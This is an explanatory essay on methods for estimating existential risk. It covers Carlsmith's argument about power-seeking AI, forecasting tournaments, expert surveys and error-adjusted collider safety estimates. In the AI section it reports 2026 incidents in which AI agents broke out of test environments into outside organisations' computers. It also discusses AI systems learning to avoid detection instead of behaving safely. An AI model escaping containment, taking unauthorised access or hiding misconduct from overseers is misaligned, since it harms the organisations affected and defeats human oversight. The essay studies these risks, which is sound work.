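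*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from a separate assessment's estimate that American research has a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance of causing an accidental pandemic each year. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year, or 1 to 45 percent by 2100. The doubling reflects a rough judgment that misuse is about as dangerous as accidents. This part of the estimate matters most to Rees, who fears a lone attacker.

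These estimates are all for a pandemic, and even 1.6 billion deaths would leave four-fifths of humanity alive. An estimate of existential risk needs one more step, the probability that the pathogen kills nearly everyone or prevents recovery, and accident reports contain no information about that.

### Six premises about artificial intelligence

The best-known chain for advanced AI is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI agents that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that can plan and understand how power would help them. He worries that such agents would seek power over people because power is useful for almost any goal.

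Open Philanthropy also asked a dozen reviewers for their own probabilities. The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with those of two reviewers, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | His running product | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such agents at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% | 77% | 75% |
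| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 90% | 30% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 98% | 98% |
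| Overall estimate | About 5% | | 65% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he used low and high values for each premise, the results ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The reviewers' median was about 3 percent, but their estimates ranged from Thorstad's 1 in 5 million to more than 77 percent from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher. Comparing the estimates step by step helps to locate the disagreement. Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agree about when the technology will arrive and how bad permanent disempowerment would be, so settling every question about the speed of AI progress would barely narrow the gap between their overall estimates. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 750 on whether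 safe agents are much harder to build and by a factor of 190 on whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of control. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all, while Kokotajlo thought there were many ways for humanity to get no useful warning.

These numbers are several years old, and the events of 2026 affect some premises much more than others. AI agents can now do long programming, research and hacking tasks, and companies compete to sell them. Carlsmith's 65 percent for the first premise therefore looks too low, and the second premise is harder to doubt. If both were certain and the other four stayed the same, his total would rise from 5 to about 10 percent. But the other four might change too. He thought 50 years was a long time to make progress on safety, so if the agents arrive early, his figure for the third premise should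 probably go up.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents also broke out of test environments and into the computers of outside organisations. Carlsmith had listed breaking out of containment and getting unauthorised access to resources among possible "warning shots". The incidents are evidence for the third premise, because they show that current training doesn't reliably prevent such behaviour. If the probability of that premise rose from 40 to 60 percent and the first two were certain, the total would be about 15 percent.

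It is unclear how these incidents affect the fourth premise. They make unsafe behaviour after release more believable, but they could also frighten developers and governments into preventing it. Carlsmith expected warning shots and allowed for this response when he chose 65 percent, but he also gave reasons not to rely on it. Developers might train a system not to get caught instead of training it to behave, and the least careful developers might carry on regardless. He compares this with climate change, which has continued even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. More capable systems would also be better at avoiding detection, so incidents could later become rarer either because the problem was solved or because it was hidden.

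The incidents provide almost no evidence about the last two premises. None of them did anything close to a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and even that would be far short of a permanent loss of human control. Whether such a loss would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on a judgment about values, which incidents can't settle. One reviewer gave that premise only 50 percent because he thought the systems' values might be just slightly wrong, or even better than ours. With Carlsmith's figures for these two premises, the total can't exceed 38 percent, even if the first four are certain.

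### Why the product can be too low or too high

A long chain easily produces a number that is too small. One cause is treating connected steps as independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is careless, in which case each of four safeguards has a 90 percent chance of failing. Otherwise the world is careful and each has a 10 percent chance. Taken alone, every safeguard has a 50 percent chance of failing, and multiplying four of these gives 6 percent. The true chance that all four fail is

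0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33 percent

The correct conditional probabilities of failure for the four safeguards are 50, 82, 89 and 90 percent, because each failure makes it more likely that the world is careless. Most people find it hard to imagine that the first three safeguards have failed and then revise their opinion of the fourth. Connected steps can also make the product too high, if an early failure would lead people to take more care.

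Another cause is reluctance to call anything nearly certain. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the argument about power-seeking AI in four steps instead of six. An estimator who never assigns any step more than 80 percent can't reach a total above 41 percent with four steps, or 26 percent with six, whatever the evidence. Critics of long arguments call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Kokotajlo and Soares raised it in their reviews.

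The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith therefore described his estimate as a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. He thought other routes, such as someone building dangerous agents out of scientific curiosity without a strong commercial incentive, might add a percentage point or two. He left out people who misuse AI to seize power themselves. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent, so he evidently thought the product missed some of the risk.

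The opposite error is to overestimate the probability because a vivid, connected story makes a disaster seem more likely. When each event appears to lead naturally to the next, an estimator may give every step 95 percent, which over five steps multiplies to 77 percent. If the right figure for each step was 80 percent, the answer should have been 33 percent. Carlsmith was uneasy that his own argument described "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with already shared his concern.

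The remedies for these errors conflict. Writing out more steps exposes a story that depends on too many things happening, but it also gives the estimator more chances to be too cautious. It can help to ask the reverse question, as Soares suggested: what would have to go right for humanity to survive? If survival needs five things to go right and each is 80 percent likely given the others, the chance of catastrophe is 67 percent. An estimator who had reached 5 percent by multiplying the steps to catastrophe would then have to find out which list was wrong.

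Carlsmith tried a version of this check by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He also rewrote both versions in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and the results agreed. But he had deliberately made the numbers consistent, and he admitted that he was already used to thinking in six premises. The check would be more informative if two people each estimated one version before seeing the other's answer.

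## Ask experts and forecasters, and test their record

Breaking Carlsmith's argument about AI into steps showed where his reviewers disagreed, but each step still depended on somebody's judgment. To avoid relying on one person, an estimator can ask many people, choose them for their knowledge or past accuracy, and reward them for being right. Researchers have tried all of these methods on existential risk, and since 2025 they have been able to check some of the answers.

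### From one opinion to a panel

Forty-five percent of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. The easiest improvement on a single opinion is a survey, which usually reports the median, or middle, answer. If each answer is the truth plus an independent error, the errors tend to cancel. An error that everyone shares won't cancel, however many people take part. Researchers often hold these surveys at conferences, where the respondents may influence each other.

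The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to let people learn from each other without just copying. A panel answers the same questions in two or more rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and anyone whose answer is far from the rest has to justify it. Everyone can then revise their answers. Some people may move towards the middle only to avoid being awkward, so a newer version, the IDEA protocol, no longer aims for consensus. Its participants argue openly but submit their final estimates anonymously.

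How a researcher asks the question can matter as much as the procedure. David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that this could ever happen. He pointed out that other natural events could be that destructive, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not, and had them consider what properties it would need. By the end, only one still called it impossible. None would let him quote them, because they thought even discussing such extremes could hurt their reputations. A survey that published names might therefore have collected lower estimates than the experts privately held.

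In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and the organisers score them. The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, her score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true chance is q, stating p instead of q adds (p − q)² to her score on average, so honesty pays. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project scored more than 2,000 people in this way and found that some were consistently accurate, even compared with professional intelligence analysts. He called them superforecasters. Their success fell off significantly on questions more than 12 months ahead.

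The Brier score is also a very weak test of skill with small probabilities. Stating 60 percent when the true probability is 50 percent worsens the score by 0.01 on average, but stating one in a million when the true probability is 1 in 100 worsens it by only 0.0001. A person can therefore become a superforecaster without showing that she can tell 1 in 100 from one in a million, and most of the argument about extinction is over probabilities in that range.

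### Why nobody can collect on extinction

In a prediction market, forecasters win or lose money instead of receiving a score from the organisers. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent will buy at 30 cents, and such trades push the price towards the crowd's estimate.

A contract on human extinction would pay out only if nobody was left to collect. Buyers could never gain from it, and sellers would keep their money in any future where they could spend it, so the price should fall to zero whether traders think the risk is 1 percent or 90 percent. A contract that pays a dollar if humanity survives is no more informative about the risk, because its holder can use the money only if people survive, and so should treat the dollar as certain. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on extinction anyway, and asks its users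 to answer it in good faith.

A prediction market could pay out on a catastrophe that left survivors, but traders would gain little from accurate forecasts if the payout were decades away. At 3 percent interest, a dollar due in 74 years is worth about 11 cents today, so the difference between a 1 percent and a 6 percent chance of receiving it is worth about half a cent. Beard and colleagues mention two ways around this problem. People could trade access to survival shelters, which should become more valuable as worry grows, or bet on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit. Prices for near misses would be informative, but someone would still have to estimate how often catastrophes occur relative to near misses.

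In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. Organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. This lets the organisers score a forecast for 2100 within days. If a team knows only that the other team's members are careful and have the same evidence, its best guess at their answer is its best guess at the truth. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that, with rules that prevent collusion and lazy guessing, honest effort becomes the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

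The idea comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by picking the faces that other people will pick, and it has the same weakness. If everyone expects everyone else to say 5 percent, then 5 percent is the winning answer whether or not it is accurate. Forecasters could have converged this way in a later tournament that Karger and Tetlock ran using the method, because the background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, and four of them were 5 percent.

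Karger and colleagues regard reciprocal scores as a silver standard, to use alongside the gold standard of real outcomes. They also defend forecasting against the objection that it is futile in a world of grey and black swans. They expect the most useful forecasters to notice short-range changes and revise quickly, so that governments can adjust in time, and they think this is worthwhile even if nobody can see decades ahead.

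### Asking the people who turn up

The best-known early survey used none of these refinements. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They suspected availability bias, ordinary optimism and pessimism, and "unpacking bias", which makes a risk seem larger when someone lists its parts separately. The sample is also a problem because people who attend a conference about catastrophes probably go because they are already worried, though they have probably also thought about the subject more than most.

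ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI. Between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of them, depending on how the question was framed, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. These percentages are shares of the respondents, not probabilities of extinction. People who work on AI know more about it than the conference guests did, but only 17 percent of those invited replied to a similar survey in 2022, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply.

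### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who helped write up the results, the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The Black Death killed about a fifth of the world's population but took decades, so it would not have counted as a catastrophe. Neither definition matches existential catastrophe. An AI takeover that left a billion people alive but permanently powerless would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's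 sense but not extinction under the tournament's definition.

Clancy (2024) describes the stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and could revise them. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and discussions and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, rewarded people for predicting their peers' answers to longer-range questions, and paid for persuasive explanations.

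The table gives the median forecasts. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the pathogen figures come from Clancy. The nuclear war figures are less certain because they come from readers who quoted the full results.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
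| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.62% | 8.14% |

The two groups differ by a factor of about two on catastrophes and pandemics but by six or more on extinction. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe implies that a catastrophe would have about a 30 percent chance of ending in extinction according to the experts, and about 11 percent according to the superforecasters. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. So more than half of the gap on extinction, on a logarithmic scale, concerns what happens after a disaster has killed a tenth of humanity, which nobody has experienced.

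The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4 percent and an AI catastrophe at 2.13 percent, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their 4 percent is within the range of 3 to 12 percent estimated from past wars for a war that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. There is no similar record for checking the AI figures.

Participants who doubted that AI could cause extinction mostly argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that 2 million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people belong to uncontacted tribes, twice as many survivors as the threshold for extinction allows. The team argued that an AI fighting for control would have little reason to hunt them down. Participants who gave higher probabilities replied that an advanced system might release an engineered pathogen, or might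 change the environment for its own purposes regardless of who lived there.

### Why the debate changed so few minds

People who share their evidence and reason well should move towards agreement. Participants in the tournament had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their views, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing clues about the distant future like good Bayesians. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome could prove them wrong for decades. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried the others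 were.

The evidence also fits a less psychological explanation, which is that small differences in what people expect of a technology add up over 78 years, so two people can agree about the next three years and still disagree about 2100. But the institute found that people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and pathogens. Expert knowledge of AI shouldn't make anyone more worried about nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement probably reflects a general view of how fragile the world is.

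Participants often blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one said that a single forecast about pandemics had taken 90 minutes, and that feedback from teammates often came more than a week later. The teams had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous, who communicated in writing. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He also recalled that many fellow superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

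### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. (The institute counts 172 in all, presumably because many of the 59 topics had several deadlines.) The clearest errors were about AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

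| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, Bayes' theorem would let us multiply these ratios, and the combined evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depend on the general pace of AI progress, so together they may provide little more evidence than one.

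The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In all of these AI and climate cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

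Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This is a problem for anyone forecasting extinction, because a rule that always predicts no change will be right about extinction every time anyone can check. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

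### From 2025 to 2100

The organisers had hoped to use the short-range results to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. But people who did well on the 38 questions were about as worried about 2100 as people who did badly, and every correlation between accuracy and a long-range risk estimate was close to zero.

The superforecasters were too slow to see AI coming, but correcting for that would leave most of their disagreement with the experts about extinction in place. The 78 superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent during the tournament. In the survey, they put it at 1 percent if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Someone who held both views would have to think AGI by 2070 no more than about 23 percent likely, since 0.225 is 22.5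 percent of 1. If AGI by 2070 were instead certain, that person's estimate would rise to 1 percent, compared with the experts' 6 percent on the same assumption. The two groups would still disagree about whether AGI would kill nearly everyone, and AI's scores on mathematics tests are poor evidence about that.

The Forecasting Research Institute now tracks opinion about the speed of AI progress through a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy experts and superforecasters, who make predictions every month (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025). Suppose the panel persuaded a superforecaster that AGI had a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070, but she still put the chance of extinction given AGI at 1 percent. Her total risk of extinction from AI would then be at least 0.4 percent, so she would have to raise her 2022 estimate or explain why AGI now looks less dangerous.

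More waiting will help test some of the forecasts. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. But waiting until then will hardly help test the forecasts of catastrophe. If the annual risk is constant, the experts' 20 percent by 2100 implies a 97.7 percent chance of no catastrophe before the end of 2030, and the superforecasters' 9 percent implies 99.0 percent. A reader who began with equal confidence in the two groups and saw no catastrophe by then would lower their confidence in the experts only from 50 to 49.7 percent.

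### Whether governments should use these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can support a probability with the frequency of similar past events, as a car insurer does, or with a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does for an asteroid. For extinction by AI, they say, forecasters have neither, so they can rely only on their judgment, and nobody can measure how good that judgment is for this kind of event. They add that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch expressed as a percentage is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

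The 2025 results support their central point, since the best available test of forecasting skill didn't show whose long-range estimates to believe. The tournament's companion survey of the public is even less reliable. Its median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when the question's wording and examples used odds.

But their argument applies to more than AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but whether the impact would end humanity is a matter of judgment, as is whether a nuclear war would lead to existential catastrophe. A government that ignored every probability based on judgment would have to ignore nearly all existential risks, and refusing to act also implies a view of how likely the danger is. Unreliable estimates can also be too low. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argues more modestly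 that the estimates are worth publishing because people who disagree about policy need a common set of numbers to disagree with. If a minister is much less worried than the experts, she can then say so, and others can ask her why.

Clancy's report suggests that the best way to use such numbers is to check whether the disagreement between them changes the decision. He asks whether faster science does more good than harm if it also makes engineered pandemics easier to start. In his model, the benefits outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percent a year to mortality and can't end civilisation. The experts' forecast of that added mortality is about 20 times the superforecasters', but both are well below 0.15 percent, so a government doesn't need to decide which group is right. When Clancy includes the risk of extinction, the forecasts differ by a factor of 140,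 and it does matter which group is right. In one version of his model, using the experts' numbers, anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare should oppose speeding up science. With the superforecasters' numbers, only someone who valued the future enormously would oppose it. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but he presents this as a personal judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, because it is a way to find policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their critics are right that finding them requires estimates. When the answer depends on which panel is used, as it does for extinction in Clancy's model, the forecasts can't settle the policy, and an official who quotes only one panel is hiding the dispute.

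### Questions to ask about any panel

1. Whom did the researchers ask? Readers of the tournament's full results report that 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a movement that has long made existential risk a priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. The label "superforecaster" may also have been loose, since one person whom the organisers apparently counted as one said he wasn't.

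2. Who dropped out? One reader gives dropout rates of 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters. When half of a group leaves, the median can mislead badly. If everyone who left would have given a lower answer than everyone who stayed, the true median for the whole group would be at or below the lowest answer on record. Nobody knows whether the people who left were less worried or just busier.

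3. What outcome did they define, and on what scale did people answer? The tournament's 6 percent is for fewer than 5,000 survivors, not for existential catastrophe, and a form that asks for percentages can push very small answers up.

4. How did they combine the answers? Suppose five experts say 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 50 percent. The median is 1 percent and the mean is about 11. The median protects the result from one careless or eccentric answer, but it would be the same if the most worried expert had said 6 percent. Someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean, and nearly all of it comes from one person, so the first thing to do is find out why she said 50.

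## Correct for flawed reasoning and add the risks up

An expert who puts the risk at 1 in a billion should explain that figure to the other experts, just as one who puts it at 50 percent should. The chance that an expert has made a mistake is usually much higher than 1 in a billion, so a very low estimate may mostly reflect her confidence in her own reasoning. An estimator therefore has to allow for mistakes in the figure for each hazard before combining the figures into a total.

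### A tiny risk and a small chance of error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety study puts a risk at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, she thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, again 1 in 1,000. Her estimate is then

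10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

Her estimate is 1 in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the researchers refined their calculation and got 1 in a trillion, her estimate would fall by only about 0.1 percent. If they claimed to have proved the catastrophe impossible, it would still be 1 in a million.

The hardest number to supply is P(X | not A), the probability the reader would give X if she learned that the argument had failed. Nobody can measure it, and the published study doesn't help, because she has to estimate it without relying on the study.

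### How often arguments fail

Error rates in research and medicine give some evidence about P(not A). Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 articles in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. The researchers who counted the retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a lower limit on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though they know that a mistake can kill.

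These figures are from 2008 or earlier and mostly concern medicine. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but Ord and colleagues give examples of three kinds they do make. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay generates heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory but an inadequate model. They ignored the contribution of one form of lithium and expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

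### The collider

Particle colliders are the best-documented case of this problem. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, some people feared it might destroy the Earth. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered three ways this could happen. The collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, push empty space into a lower energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything, or produce a strangelet, a lump of hypothetical matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. The review found no reason to delay the collider's opening.

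The main reassurance was the cosmic-ray argument. High-energy particles from space have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and these bodies are still here. The argument is good, but critics found several gaps in it.

One gap concerns the speed of what a collision creates. A cosmic ray hits stationary matter, so its products fly off fast and may pass through the Moon without doing anything. Two beams that meet head-on can leave their products moving slowly enough to settle inside the Earth. To address this, a team of physicists considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space, whose slowed products would end up inside newly forming stars and might make them explode. From the number of exploding stars, they put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year of operation. But their argument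 took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

Another gap concerns what the Moon's survival can rule out. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, if a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon over its lifetime, so the Moon could not have survived. But if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be about one, and the Moon would have had a probability of e⁻¹, or 37 percent, of escaping. Its survival is therefore little evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk, which is far too high when the whole planet is at stake. (The paper also corrects a slip of its own,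 since an earlier version had listed another team's risk bounds in the wrong order.)

The last gap is the observation selection effect, which means that survivors would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* by using the Earth's age. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given planet less than once in a billion years, and used this to put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion a year. By then, RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the earlier argument.

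Ord and colleagues present this as a flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found and fixed. But *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims that the fix contains its own fundamental error, and that the rate of catastrophes can't be inferred from the date of the Earth's formation. The objection is clearest for a disaster that strikes planets only after they have formed, because an early planet and a late one would then have the same chance of lasting 4.5 billion years. Finding ourselves on a late one is therefore no evidence either way. The bound might still hold for a catastrophe that also stopped new planets from forming.

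The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reaches higher energies than RHIC, and its safety case was stronger. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) argues that any microscopic black holes should decay before reaching the walls of the detector. If that theory is wrong and they are stable, the ones that cosmic rays create would get stuck inside the Earth or other bodies, and the survival of those bodies limits how fast such a black hole could grow. Ord and colleagues praise a related analysis by the physicists Giddings and Mangano for arranging arguments in this way, so that a later one still works if an earlier one fails. If three arguments each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million cases.

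Ord and colleagues still thought the safety case incomplete. If the LHC destroyed the Earth, it would kill 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. For society to accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had offered a reason to put it that low. The numbers are only an illustration, and Ord and colleagues weren't claiming that the LHC was likely to do any harm. It has since run for years without incident.

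Martin Rees has raised the same problem. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, he imagined a Congressional committee asking Carroll whether there was less than a 1 in a billion chance that he was wrong. Rees thought the main danger was that the theory might be completely mistaken. But he would still have gone ahead with the collider, because it also had a minute chance of leading to a discovery that solved the world's energy problems forever. If that chance were 1,000 times the chance of disaster, he said, it might justify the risk.

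### What keeps the correction under control

Any argument can be wrong, but correcting for that doesn't make everything dangerous. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that because no known mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, holding on to the pencil is as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. They don't cancel for colliders, because physicists could describe specific ways for things to go wrong. The stakes matter too, since an extra 1 in a million chance of a house fire isn't worth anybody's time.

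They also apply the correction to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are mistaken and readers should take safety studies at face value. The reader's figure for the 1 in a billion risk would then be

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the published one.

The correction can also pull high estimates down. P(X) is a weighted average, so doubt about an argument always moves the estimate towards the figure the reader would give if the argument were unsound. Suppose an argument implies an 80 percent chance of catastrophe from AI, but a reader sees a 40 percent chance that it is unsound, in which case she would put the risk at 5 percent. Her estimate should be 50 percent.

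Ord and colleagues say that correcting for a possible flaw in an argument hardly matters for moderate probabilities, and might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent. That holds when a flaw is very unlikely, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is far too optimistic for an argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If an argument implies a 10 percent risk but has an even chance of being flawed, and a forecaster would estimate 1 percent without it, her corrected figure is 5.5 percent. She should make this correction only once, because a person who states 10 percent as her overall credence has presumably allowed for her doubts already.

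Much of the disagreement about AI is over what to believe when the arguments are weak. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Toby Ord says that starting from a tiny probability and demanding proof may help prevent false alarms in scientific debate, but he thinks it is not a good way to form beliefs. Koehler objected that people would then have to worry most about whatever they understood least. Ord agreed that uncertainty alone isn't enough, and said he would be much less concerned about AI without positive arguments for danger, such as the comparison with humans, whose intelligence gives them control over the future of other species. A sceptic could accept Ord's view of how to form beliefs and still think this comparison weak.

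### Combining the hazards

Once the estimator has a corrected probability for each hazard, she can work out the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe. If the hazards are independent, this is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The best-known figures to try this on are in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gives his personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years.

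| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
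| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

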